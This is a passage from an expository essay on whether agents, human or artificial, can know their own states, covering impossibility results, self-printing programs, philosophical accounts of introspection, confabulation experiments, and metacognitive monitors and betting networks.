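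Property D is peculiar, though, because its definition refers to the observer's own answer. A second observer could easily detect it by watching what the first one answers. Aerts accepts this kind of check, but points out that the second observer then has the same problem with itself. He also accepts that real observers can detect many properties with a high probability of success. On his account, however, they can't observe whether an observation was perfect, just as the three-bit machine's record can't reveal a fault in its wiring. The argument also requires the observer to answer every time. An agent that can answer "I don't know" will not detect D perfectly, but it need never be wrong about it.

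David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves related limits that hold whatever the laws of physics are. They imply that no device could predict the future without error, even in a classical universe without chaos. Wolpert compares these limits to the halting theorem, by which no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

### The regress argument

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, argue that no artificial agent can be aware of everything it does. By their definition, being aware of a process means observing it and having a model that predicts it. They first argue that no process can be aware of itself:

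1. Suppose that a process is aware of itself.
2. Its awareness is then part of the process.
3. To be aware of the process, it must also be aware of that part.
4. This further awareness is part of the process too, so step 3 applies again, and so on without end.
5. Every process uses at least some minimum amount of computation, and the agent has only a finite amount.
6. The series therefore cannot be completed, and no process is aware of itself.

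They also assume that awareness can lag behind a process only by a limited time, so the agent can't put off the later levels forever.

To extend the result to whole agents, they draw an arrow from each process to every process it is aware of. If a process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process. Otherwise, they treat a connected group of processes as one larger process. By the first argument, this larger process cannot be aware of itself, so there is still something the agent is unaware of.

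The weak point is step 3, which assumes that being aware of a whole requires separate awareness of each of its parts. Brcic and Yampolskiy's own account of awareness doesn't support this, because it requires the model of a process to be simpler than the process. A simpler model has to leave something out, and it may well leave out the modelling itself. A computer's task manager, for example, has an entry for each running program, including itself, showing how much memory it uses. It could forecast its own memory use from recent values without a further entry describing that entry. Step 4 is doubtful too, because one representation can cover many levels. If a program stores the rule "every process on this machine slows down when memory is short", the rule also applies to the process that stores it.

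If awareness has to include every detail, the regress argument's conclusion is right but adds little to what counting states already shows. If awareness can be partial, the argument fails, though part of the result about whole agents still holds. If awareness never runs in a circle, a finite set of processes must include at least one that no other process is aware of. This matters for any design that adds monitors to watch other monitors. If circles are allowed, two processes could be aware of each other, but Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether any but trivial processes can do this.

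### Programs that print themselves

The best reply to the regress argument is a program that contains a complete description of itself. This sounds impossible, because the program's text would have to include a copy of the text, which would include another copy, and so on. But there is a way to do it, and it also works in English:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

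Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the instruction itself. The same trick takes two lines in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second prints the template after inserting the template itself, in quotation marks, at the slot marked `%r`. (The `\n` becomes a line break and the `%%` a single percent sign.) The output is exactly these two lines. The program avoids the endless series of copies because the template contains only a slot for a copy of itself, and the same text serves as both the pattern and the material that fills it.

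Kleene's recursion theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, shows that this is possible in any general-purpose programming language. Number all the programs, and let φᵢ be the function that program *i* computes. The theorem states that for any computable procedure *f* that turns each program into a program, there is some program *n* that *f* turns into one with the same behaviour:

$$\varphi_{f(n)} = \varphi_n$$

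Svozil uses the theorem to construct a program that describes itself. There is a simple procedure *r* that takes any number *y* and produces a program that ignores its input and prints *y*. By the recursion theorem, some program *n* behaves exactly like *r*(*n*). So for any input *x*,

$$\varphi_n(x) = \varphi_{r(n)}(x) = n$$

Program *n* prints its own number, which completely describes it. The same method produces programs that do other things with their own descriptions, such as measuring their length.

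But a program also has a running state, which changes while its code stays the same. As the Python program runs, the computer has to keep track of which line it has reached and what it has printed so far. In a language model, the weights are roughly like code and the activations like running state, so even a model that could print all its weights might have no information about its current activations. Svozil also points out that, because of the halting theorem, even a deterministic system with a complete description of its own code can't predict everything it will do.

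A self-printing program also does not meet the grounding condition. If someone adds a comment to the end of its second line, the program still prints the line without the comment, because it reconstructs the line from the template instead of reading it. A program that opened its own file and printed the contents would include the comment. The self-printing program proves that a finite object can contain a complete description of its own code, but it is a poor model of how an agent could find out about itself.

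### Complete descriptions of an earlier state

Even a running machine can hold a complete description of its own state, provided the description is of an earlier moment. For example, a machine might have 100 bits in use and another 100 that are known to be blank. Copying the first 100 bits into the blank ones gives it a complete record of its state just before the copying, because the other 100 were known to be blank. This is consistent with Breuer's theorem, which concerns present states. A laptop does much the same when it hibernates and saves its memory to disk.

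Such a copy uses up blank memory, so the next one needs more of it or has to overwrite the last. Gonda and colleagues call such memory, whose starting state is at least partly known, a "ready state". In their model, no physical process can make a ready state more informative. They also find that observers are more limited in predicting an object's future state than in inferring its past state.

Copying can also disturb the original. In the particle model of *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, this disturbance prevents an observer from learning even the complete state an object was in before the measurement. The problem matters little for a digital computer, which can copy a bit without changing it. A language model also keeps activations from earlier tokens and can use them later, as Gemma seems to do with its stored assessment of an answer. A model's report can therefore be based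 on a state that was computed before the report began.

### Facts that remain within reach

An agent rarely needs a complete description of its state. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues that any physical system with a finite capacity for preserving information has distinct microstates that its self-model cannot tell apart, and that discarding such detail makes self-modelling possible. Memory chips also discard detail that the computer doesn't need. A memory cell can hold many slightly different amounts of charge, but the computer reads them all as either 0 or 1. Similarly, the reporter can store the answerer's credence to the nearest per cent in seven bits, which have 128 possible values, without recording the other numbers in the network.

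The limits also matter less if the agent only needs to be probably right. If the three-bit machine's wiring copies the answerer's bit correctly 99% of the time, all eight states can occur and Breuer's theorem applies in full, but the record still identifies the machine's complete state 99% of the time. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that impossibility results become much less strict once inference can be uncertain.

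These proofs show that two states must share a record, that some property can't be detected perfectly, or that some process must go unobserved. None of them shows that an agent can't know some particular useful fact about itself. Which states share a record depends on how the agent works, and a designer can often make the differences that matter show up in the record.

The exceptions are facts that depend on the record itself. Let *r* be a single recording bit, let *x* be the rest of the machine's state, and let *f*(*x*, *r*) be 1 if some fact about the machine holds and 0 if it does not. The record is correct when

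$$r = f(x, r)$$

For any *x*, there are only four possibilities: *f* is always 0, always 1, always equal to *r* or always the opposite of *r*. Only the last makes a correct record impossible. Logic therefore rules out a correct record only for yes/no facts that the record itself would reverse, such as property D or a prediction that the agent reads and then defies. Whether "Sydney" was ahead of "Canberra" until late in the process is not such a fact. If an agent can't report it, the explanation lies in how its developers built and trained it, and finding that explanation takes experiments on the agent.

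## Inner observation, inference and the self-blind agent

An agent that can't describe its complete state can still know most particular facts about itself, but that doesn't explain how it would find them out. Suppose someone asks the agent that printed "Canberra, 80%" whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its reporter could look up what the answerer has stored, or it could infer the answer from what the agent has printed so far. The agent might not need a reporter, because the answerer could consider again what Australia's capital is and say yes. Philosophers have defended all three as accounts of how people know their own minds, and call them inner sense, self-interpretation and transparency respectively. On a fourth account, called constitutive, believing something and knowing that one believes it are not fully separate.

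### Inner sense

On the inner-sense account, people detect their own mental states by something like perception. The philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought the process was quick, simple and more or less continuous, and that the scan was a different state from the one it scanned.

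In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich propose a Monitoring Mechanism that copies a representation from the "Belief Box", their label for all the representations that function as beliefs, wherever these are in the brain. The mechanism inserts the copy into the schema "I believe that ___" and puts the result back in the box. Given "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it produces "I believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia". They say this would be trivial to implement, which is true for a program with a labelled list of beliefs.

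The mechanism can work without any understanding of what beliefs do. Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, for example to explain why someone acted. They think people reason about their own minds using the same general knowledge of psychology that they apply to others. They argue that either ability can fail without the other. On their reading of the clinical evidence, autistic people do badly at reasoning about minds but can describe their own thoughts, while people with schizophrenia show the reverse pattern.

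Alvin Goldman, another defender of inner sense, raised two objections to this mechanism. A state is a belief rather than a desire because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, and a simple copier can't detect those causal relations. Copying also loses the strength of the belief, since "I believe that Canberra is the capital" is the same sentence whether the agent is 60% or 99% confident. An engineer could solve both problems by storing a type and a credence with each sentence. A trained network has no such labels, so its monitor would first have to learn which activations carry beliefs and how strong those beliefs are.

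### Self-interpretation

On the self-interpretation account, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by applying a theory to evidence. Gilbert Ryle stressed the evidence of outward behaviour, though he accepted that people also notice their own "twinges" and "silent soliloquies". The psychologist Alison Gopnik drew on studies of children, who begin to attribute false beliefs to themselves no earlier than to others. A child who has just been tricked may fail to report the false belief they held a moment ago. Gopnik thinks self-knowledge feels direct only because everyone is an expert at it, just as a chess master seems to simply see that a move is strong.

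Behaviour can't be the only evidence people have about their own minds, because people who are sitting still can say what they are thinking. Experimenters have confirmed some of these reports. In one study that Nichols and Stich cite, people judged whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported running through a stretch of the alphabet in their heads, and the time they had taken correlated with the number of letters they reported. By contrast, when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying a 1, which was not how it had found the answer.

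Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, responds to this difficulty by including more kinds of evidence. He holds that a single "mindreading" faculty interprets both oneself and others, and that in one's own case it also receives inner speech and mental images, but never the judgement or decision behind them.

### Invented reasons

The best-known evidence for self-interpretation comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

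In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", before a word-association task. The pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third said they had probably had an effect, but these reports didn't match the size of the effect. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for at least one, the number of people who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

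Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made it a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first given some of them a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

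People who make such mistakes may still have some inside information, so comparing them with outsiders is more informative. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave participants a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effects such details would have. The table shows how the participants' reports correlated with the details' actual effects and with the outsiders' guesses.

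| Rating | Reports and actual effects | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared theories about what influences such judgements, and that only the theory about intelligence was correct. Each correlation covers only five details, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the pattern resembles what Blandfort and Pawar found in language models, whose predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general.

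The experiments provide less evidence about whether people know what they think. The shoppers presumably knew which stockings they preferred, and Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty. Nichols and Stich accordingly classify the mistakes as errors in reasoning about mental states, not in detecting them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning and retrospection. This reply is persuasive, because if position caused a choice, the shopper would probably have chosen differently had the stockings been in another order, and she can't observe that by attending to her thoughts. Nisbett and Wilson add that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they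 did not coach people to watch their own thinking before testing them.

Carruthers argues that people also get their own attitudes wrong. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Those who believe they chose freely to write it report weaker opposition afterwards, or even support, while those who believe they had little choice report no change. Carruthers thinks that writing the essay did not change the students' minds, partly because the two groups' arguments are usually equally good. Also, students who are first asked how important the issue is call it unimportant and then report the same opposition as before. He concludes that the students say whatever makes them feel better about having written the essay. If they had direct access to their real belief, they would know they were lying and feel worse.

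That is good evidence that people misreport some attitudes, but it doesn't show that they have no direct access to any attitude. Carruthers replies that anyone who believes in two methods must explain when people use each, and that nobody has done so in a way that fits all the data. A comment published with his essay raises a difficulty for his own view. To infer from the inner words "fees should not rise" that I believe this, I need to know that my inner speech usually matches my beliefs, and I could hardly have checked that without some other access to my beliefs. An artificial agent could avoid this problem, because its developers could measure its credences and train the reporter to match them.

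### Considering the weather

If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you think about the clouds and the forecast, not your own mind. This is the central idea of transparency accounts. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) traces them to Gareth Evans, who wrote that to say whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to the same facts he would consider if asked whether there will be one. The philosopher Alex Byrne turned this into a rule, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*: "If p, believe that you believe that p".

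In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Byrne (2011) asks how inferring "I believe it is raining" from "it is raining" could yield knowledge. It often rains without a given person believing that it is, so rain is poor evidence of anyone's beliefs. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) says that the step, considered as an inference, "seems epistemically terrible". Yet its conclusion is reliably true, because you can draw it only from what you take to be the case, and taking something to be the case is believing it. The conclusion is true even if you are wrong about the rain. It also depends on the belief it describes, as self-knowledge requires, since you would not have drawn it without that belief.

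An answerer could follow this rule without a reporter, by answering "yes" to "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital?" whenever it would answer "yes" to "Is Canberra the capital?" Its answers would be much the same as those from Nichols and Stich's copier, but the copier handles the sentence about Canberra as an item in the agent's memory, whereas the rule handles it as a fact about Australia. It could be hard to tell which of the two a trained network uses.

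In *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, Byrne extends the account to intentions and mental states in general. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* denies that the method explains privileged access even to beliefs. One reason for doubt is that the question may prompt a new judgement. Someone who has never thought about a third world war will form a view when asked, and they can't use the rule to find out that they had none a minute earlier.

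The method has more trouble with other questions about oneself:

- *How confident are you?* The forecast may put the chance of rain at 70%. That suggests how confident you should be, but you may have been much less confident when you left your umbrella at home.
- *What were you thinking just now?* Perhaps you were wondering whether you had shut the window. The window may be open or shut, but neither fact shows that you were thinking about it.
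- *Why did you take the umbrella?* Rain is a good reason to take one, but you may have taken it out of habit.

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have made the last of these mistakes. When asked why they had chosen a pair of stockings, they could look at the stockings and find plausible reasons, such as the knit or the sheerness. Those would have been good reasons if the pairs had not been identical.

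### George, the self-blind agent

Sydney Shoemaker defended a constitutive account, on which the belief that one believes something has that first belief as an essential part. A brain state counts as a belief only within a larger system that uses it as one. Shoemaker suggested that the belief that it is raining, together with the system that makes it a belief, might be part of what makes up the belief that one believes it is raining. If so, a rational agent with the concept of belief has little left to detect. His main argument starts by assuming the opposite:

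1. If introspection is like perception, an agent's beliefs exist independently of its awareness of them.
2. If they are independent, an agent could be fully rational and understand what beliefs are, yet have no introspective access to its own, much as an intelligent person can be blind. Such an agent would be *self-blind*. It could learn about its beliefs only as others do, for instance by watching its own behaviour.
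3. Because the agent is rational, it would still behave in every way as if it knew its beliefs.
4. An agent that behaves in every way as if it knew its beliefs is not self-blind.
5. Self-blindness is therefore impossible, and introspection is not like perception.

Shoemaker calls his self-blind agent George. George is rational, so he doesn't give himself away by saying things like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that such statements can be true but are absurd to assert, which is known as Moore's paradox. George also knows to answer "Do you believe it is raining?" as he would answer "Is it raining?" When he has only a hunch about his lost keys, he can say "I believe they are in my office". Shoemaker asks how we could be sure, if nothing sets George apart, that everyone isn't self-blind. He takes this to show that the idea of self-blindness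 is absurd. Rey (2013), in *We Are Not All 'Self‐Blind'*, finds it ironic that Gopnik and Carruthers have proposed that humans actually are close to self-blind.

Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, challenge the third step. Suppose the cat comes in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but George notices that he is going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. His evidence suggests both that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it, so he should be visibly puzzled. Shoemaker replied that George's evidence about his own beliefs must include his evidence about the weather, which points to his believing that it is raining. Byrne and Paul answer that having evidence means believing it, so George would already have to know some of his own beliefs, which is what is in dispute.

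The third step is also limited to beliefs. George could not use his trick to say what he was thinking a minute ago. Shoemaker offered separate arguments for other mental states, but these are less convincing. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) considers an agent that automatically corrects for red light and judges a white wall to be white, without access to how the wall looks to it. If it didn't know the lighting, it couldn't say how the wall looked, which would reveal its self-blindness. According to the guide, there is no reason to conclude that such an agent is impossible.

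Even if George behaves exactly like everyone else, he may do so without introspection. Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness, and that third-person evidence could explain how George avoids Moore's absurdity. George would then know his beliefs without being able to introspect them. Byrne and Paul suggest that he might be faking self-knowledge, or that rational agents might have a backup for their inner sense. Similarly, people with red-green colour blindness use other cues so well that most don't realise they have it until they take special tests, but this doesn't show that normal colour vision is a myth.

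Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, rejects several arguments from the paradox to the claim that rationality requires self-knowledge. He lists rival explanations of the paradox, including some based on the aims of communication. For example, if George tells you it is raining and adds that he doesn't believe it, he undermines your reason to take his word for it. George could avoid this by understanding how conversation works, without looking inward.

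Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, accepts for the sake of argument that self-blindness is impossible, but objects to the second step. Two things can be separate and still always occur together in a certain kind of agent. If the law counts a car as roadworthy only when its speedometer works, then every roadworthy car has a working speedometer, but the car's speed and the reading on the dial are still different things. Parrott thinks being rational similarly requires self-knowledge. He imagines noticing that he keeps checking the locks and looking over his shoulder, and inferring that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. His behaviour is evidence about his belief, but not about the neighbourhood. A rational agent takes its beliefs to depend on reasons for thinking them true, so it needs a way of knowing them that doesn't rest on behavioural evidence alone. A rational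 agent therefore couldn't be self-blind like George, even if its beliefs and its beliefs about them were entirely separate states.

Parrott's objection is the most damaging, because he accepts that self-blindness is impossible but denies that Shoemaker's conclusion follows. Rey doesn't accept the impossibility. He thinks whether people are self-blind is an empirical question that arguments from the concept of mind can't settle. But he doubts that people could infer their attitudes from sensations, behaviour and context as reliably as they seem to know them. He suggests that many of the mind's subroutines tag their outputs, much as a computer marks its documents, and that introspection consists in attending to these tags. Tags could also answer Goldman's question about how a monitor tells beliefs from desires. The confidence assessment that Gemma seems to store just after finishing an answer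 resembles such a tag.

### Predictions for a built agent

These accounts are about people, but each implies something different about the agent that answered "Canberra". An experimenter could test most of these differences by disabling parts of the agent or changing its evidence.

| Account | How the agent learns that it believes Canberra is the capital | What an experimenter should find | Separate monitor needed? |
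|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | A reporter reads the answerer's stored state | Disabling the reporter ends the reports but leaves the answers about Australia intact | Yes |
| Self-interpretation | A general interpreter infers it from the agent's words, behaviour and context | The interpreter does equally well on another agent when given the same kind of evidence | No, but it needs an interpreter |
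| Transparency | The answerer considers Australia again | Changing the answer about Australia changes the self-report with it | No |
| Constitutive | In a rational agent, having the belief already includes being able to recognise it | Removing all ability to recognise the belief also damages the belief or the agent's rationality | No |

The constitutive prediction is the hardest to test, because if the agent kept answering questions about Australia after losing every ability to recognise its beliefs, a defender could say that it was no longer rational or that it had never had beliefs. The self-interpretation row needs a qualification because Carruthers's interpreter receives inner speech. An agent built on his plan would therefore need some internal connection to carry that speech, though not one that reads beliefs directly.

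An agent could use several of these methods at once. Nichols and Stich expect people to use both a monitor and a theory, but they leave open which prevails when the two disagree. A designer could settle this in advance by having the agent record which method produced each self-report.

Transparency makes a monitor unnecessary for simple questions about what the agent believes. A monitor would be more useful for finding out how confident the agent was before the question, or which other cities it considered, because transparency can't recover either. Both methods have more difficulty explaining why the agent chose Canberra, because a record of the agent's states doesn't by itself show what would have happened if the question had been worded differently. The agent, or someone else, would have to reword the question and test it again.

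## The case for a separate monitor

An agent can report a belief by considering the world again, but it can't notice its own mistakes that way. If it answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney and then considers the question again in the same way, it will get "Sydney" again. To notice the mistake, it needs something that can conflict with the answer it just gave. Many researchers have used a monitor for this.

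### Watching another brain

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set out the idea in *B-Brains*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagined an A-brain that deals with the outside world and a B-brain that deals only with A. B can observe and influence what happens inside A. If A seems to be repeating itself, B makes it stop and do something else. If A is lost in detail, B makes it take a broader view.

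In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky compares B to a manager who can supervise A without understanding how A works. This makes a B-brain easy to build, because recognising repetition takes much less knowledge than solving the problem A is stuck on. B's lack of knowledge also limits what it can notice. A B-brain that knows nothing about Australia could tell that the answerer is repeating itself, but not that it has confidently named the wrong city.

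Psychologists who study how people judge their own memories use a similar scheme. Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognitive processes into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level. They call the flow of information up from the object level monitoring, and the flow of instructions back down control. For example, a student who judges that chemistry is going badly is monitoring, and one who then spends another hour on it is exercising control. Control also changes the thing being monitored, which causes its own problems. Nelson and Narens also hold that the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object level, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*. Their levels are levels of processing, so the scheme doesn't by itself require two separate pieces of machinery.

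### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, describe a working design of this kind. They wanted to make AI systems less brittle, meaning less likely to fail completely when something unexpected happens. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in a desert race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. The vehicle could have detected a problem by comparing its expected forward progress with its actual progress, even without sensing the fence.

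Their *metacognitive loop* has three steps:

1. **Notice.** The system compares what it expected with what it observes. A mismatch is an anomaly.
2. **Assess.** It compares the anomaly with a stored list of known types, each with possible responses.
3. **Guide.** It chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it is working. If nothing on the list fits, it can ask for help, try things at random or give up.

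Anderson and Perlis implement the loop in a logic that tracks the passage of time during reasoning. Suppose the system expects to meet a friend for lunch at noon. At noon it adds "I see my friend" to its beliefs based on this expectation, but its perception adds "I don't see my friend". A rule that looks for direct contradictions finds the pair, and the system classifies the problem as a missed appointment and phones the friend.

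The experimenters tested the loop on agents that learn from rewards, in an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. They let the agents learn a good strategy over 10,000 actions, then abruptly changed the rewards. The bigger the change, the worse the standard agents did afterwards. Agents with a crude monitor, which made them relearn everything after three violated expectations, did better than the standard agents when the change was large. Agents whose monitor chose between doing nothing, making a small adjustment and relearning did best overall, although they did less well after medium-sized changes.

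Another of their systems takes instructions about trains. A user says "Send the Boston train to New York", sees the wrong train leave, and says "No, send the Boston train to New York". An older system sent the same train again. The new one keeps a record of how it interpreted each request, so it can infer that it may have picked the wrong train in Boston and pick another. This is self-knowledge, though modest, because the system traces the error to a particular step in its own earlier reasoning.

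In all these cases, however, something outside the agent revealed the problem: a drop in rewards, an absent friend or a user saying "No". An agent that has just answered a quiz question often gets no such signal.

### Why one signal is not enough

People can notice some errors without being told. In simple laboratory tasks they quickly signal that they have pressed the wrong button, and electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic response to errors at around the moment of the press. This ability is the basis of the main argument for a second source of information:

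1. An agent must sometimes notice its own error at once, before anything outside it reveals the error.
2. To notice an error, it must judge the answer it gave to be less likely than some alternative. With two options, this means that its confidence in its choice is below 50%.
3. A signal that fully determined the choice cannot also count against it. If the signal had favoured the other option, the agent would have chosen that option.
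4. The agent therefore needs a signal that is at least partly independent of the one that determined its choice.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, turn this argument into a mathematical model. Suppose the truth *d* is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. For example, a cloud of dots may be drifting right or left. The agent gets two noisy readings of it:

$$X_{\text{act}} = d + \text{noise}, \qquad X_{\text{conf}} = d + \text{noise}$$

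In the simplest case the two noises are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The agent chooses +1 if *X*_act is above zero and −1 otherwise. It then works out its confidence from *X*_conf and the choice it made, without access to *X*_act.

Now suppose the agent chose +1, but its confidence reading is −1.5. How likely is it that the choice was right?

The confidence reading is 2.5 away from +1 and only 0.5 away from −1. Using the normal distribution, the ratio of the probabilities of such a reading in the two cases is

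$$\frac{P(X_{\text{conf}}=-1.5 \mid d=+1)}{P(X_{\text{conf}}=-1.5 \mid d=-1)} = \frac{e^{-2.5^2/2}}{e^{-0.5^2/2}} = e^{-3} \approx 0.050$$

The choice is evidence too. If the truth is +1, the choice reading is above zero 84.1% of the time, and if the truth is −1, only 15.9% of the time:

$$\frac{P(\text{chose }+1 \mid d=+1)}{P(\text{chose }+1 \mid d=-1)} = \frac{0.841}{0.159} \approx 5.30$$

Since both truths were equally likely to begin with and the noises are independent, the odds that the choice was right are the product of the two ratios:

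$$0.050 \times 5.30 \approx 0.264, \qquad P(\text{right}) = \frac{0.264}{1.264} \approx 21\%$$

The agent should conclude that it has probably made a mistake. The confidence reading alone would put the probability that its choice was right at about 5%. Taking the choice itself into account raises this to 21%, because the agent's choices are usually right. For the same reason, a neutral confidence reading of 0 leaves the agent 84% confident in its choice.

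Confidence in a choice of +1 falls below 50% when the confidence reading is below about −0.83. With these settings the agent is wrong 16% of the time, detects 57% of its errors, and wrongly doubts about 3% of its correct choices.

Now suppose the agent has only one reading, *x*, and uses it for both purposes. If it chose +1, then *x* must be above zero, and its confidence is

$$P(d=+1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

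This is always above 50% when *x* is positive. A weak reading can bring the agent's confidence close to 50% but never below it, so the agent can be unsure of its choice but can never conclude that it was probably wrong.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, because the noise in the two readings is partly shared. A blurred picture, for instance, affects every reading the agent takes from it. In the example, a correlation of 0.6 lowers the answer only from 21% to 20%, but the readings conflict less often. Noise that causes a wrong choice now tends to skew the confidence reading as well, so the agent detects only about 30% of its errors. At a correlation of 0.9 it detects about 13%, and when the readings are identical it detects none.

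The calculation also requires the agent to know its own reliability. If it wrongly believed that the noise in its choice reading had a standard deviation of 0.5, it would give its choice much more weight and be 68% confident instead of 21%. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) proposes that brains combine an estimate of the current noise with learned expectations about how noisy such signals usually are. On this account, a wrong expectation can make people misjudge their own vision even when the current estimate is good.

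Fleming and Daw point out that the same calculation could be used to judge someone else's choice. You would combine your own view of the dots, the direction the other person says they are moving, and a rough idea of how good that person's eyesight is. The model therefore gives limited support to an inner-sense account of self-knowledge. The confidence calculation has no access to the signal behind the choice. It uses separate evidence about the world, together with the choice, to infer what that signal probably was, which is closer to self-interpretation.

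### Networks that bet on other networks

Fleming and Daw's agent knows in advance how its readings relate to the truth, but a trained network has to learn this. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) starts by distinguishing knowledge *in* a network from knowledge *for* it. In the 1980s, for example, Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on the family trees of an Italian and an English family. Some of its internal units came to respond to nationality, although no input mentioned it. The network could use this information only to complete family relationships.

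Cleeremans and colleagues' remedy was a second network that takes the first one's internal activity as input. In their main simulation, an *answering network* learned to recognise digits from the seven segments of a digital-watch display. A *betting network* received the activity of the answering network's 100 internal units and learned to bet high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong.

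Early in training, the answering network got most digits wrong, and nearly all the betting network's bets were low. Later, most answers were right and most bets were high. In between, after about 40 rounds of training, half the answers were right and the bets were no better than chance. Betting low when answers are usually wrong requires only a rough idea of the overall success rate. The bets were therefore worst when a good score depended on telling right answers from wrong ones. They improved after that, but so did the answers, so the overall percentage of good bets doesn't show how much the betting network had learned about individual answers.

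In *Know Thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) tried to simulate three experiments in which people bet on their own decisions. One tested GY, a blindsight patient who can locate objects in a part of his visual field where he reports seeing nothing. With faint stimuli he was right 74% of the time, but didn't bet to his advantage. In the simulation, an answering network tried to reproduce its input, and a betting network received the difference between the input and this reproduction. The betting network made good bets (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one) 66% of the time with clear stimuli and 48.5% of the time with faint ones, although the answers were about equally accurate.

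The authors consider this a close match to GY, but their detailed figures suggest otherwise:

| | Right after a high bet | Right after a low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, clear stimuli | 92% | 66% |
| Networks, faint stimuli | 94% | 72% |
| GY, faint stimuli | 67% | 76% |

The networks' bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones with both kinds of stimuli. The main difference when the stimuli were faint was that the networks bet high less often. GY's bets, by contrast, contained no useful information about his accuracy.

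Pasquali and colleagues' second simulation provides better evidence of a general monitoring skill. They first trained the betting network on random patterns and froze it. They then reset the answering network and trained it briefly to recognise letter strings that followed an artificial grammar. The answering network was right 81% of the time when the bet was high and 65% when it was low. The betting network had never been trained on this task, so it must have learned something about errors that was not specific to one kind of material.

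The task made betting considerably easier, though, because the answering network had to reproduce its input, so the difference between input and output directly measured its error. Most tasks don't put the right answer in the input. The third simulation, a card game in which players learn which decks pay best, didn't, so its betting network had to read the answering network's internal units instead and learn from the wins and losses that followed.

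### Monitors in game-playing agents

*Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (Vargas Mazuera, 2025) extended this work to agents that learn to play games. Its system, MAPS, combines a betting network with a "cascade", in which activity builds up over 50 small steps instead of all at once. Vargas Mazuera tested the two additions separately and together, so the monitor's contribution can be identified.

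The table shows average scores in five simplified Atari games after training, with three runs of each agent. The last column gives scores for an established agent for comparison, an actor-critic agent, in which one part selects actions and another estimates how good they are.

| Game | Standard agent | Cascade only | Betting network only | Both (MAPS) | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
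| Asterix | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 29.6 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 |

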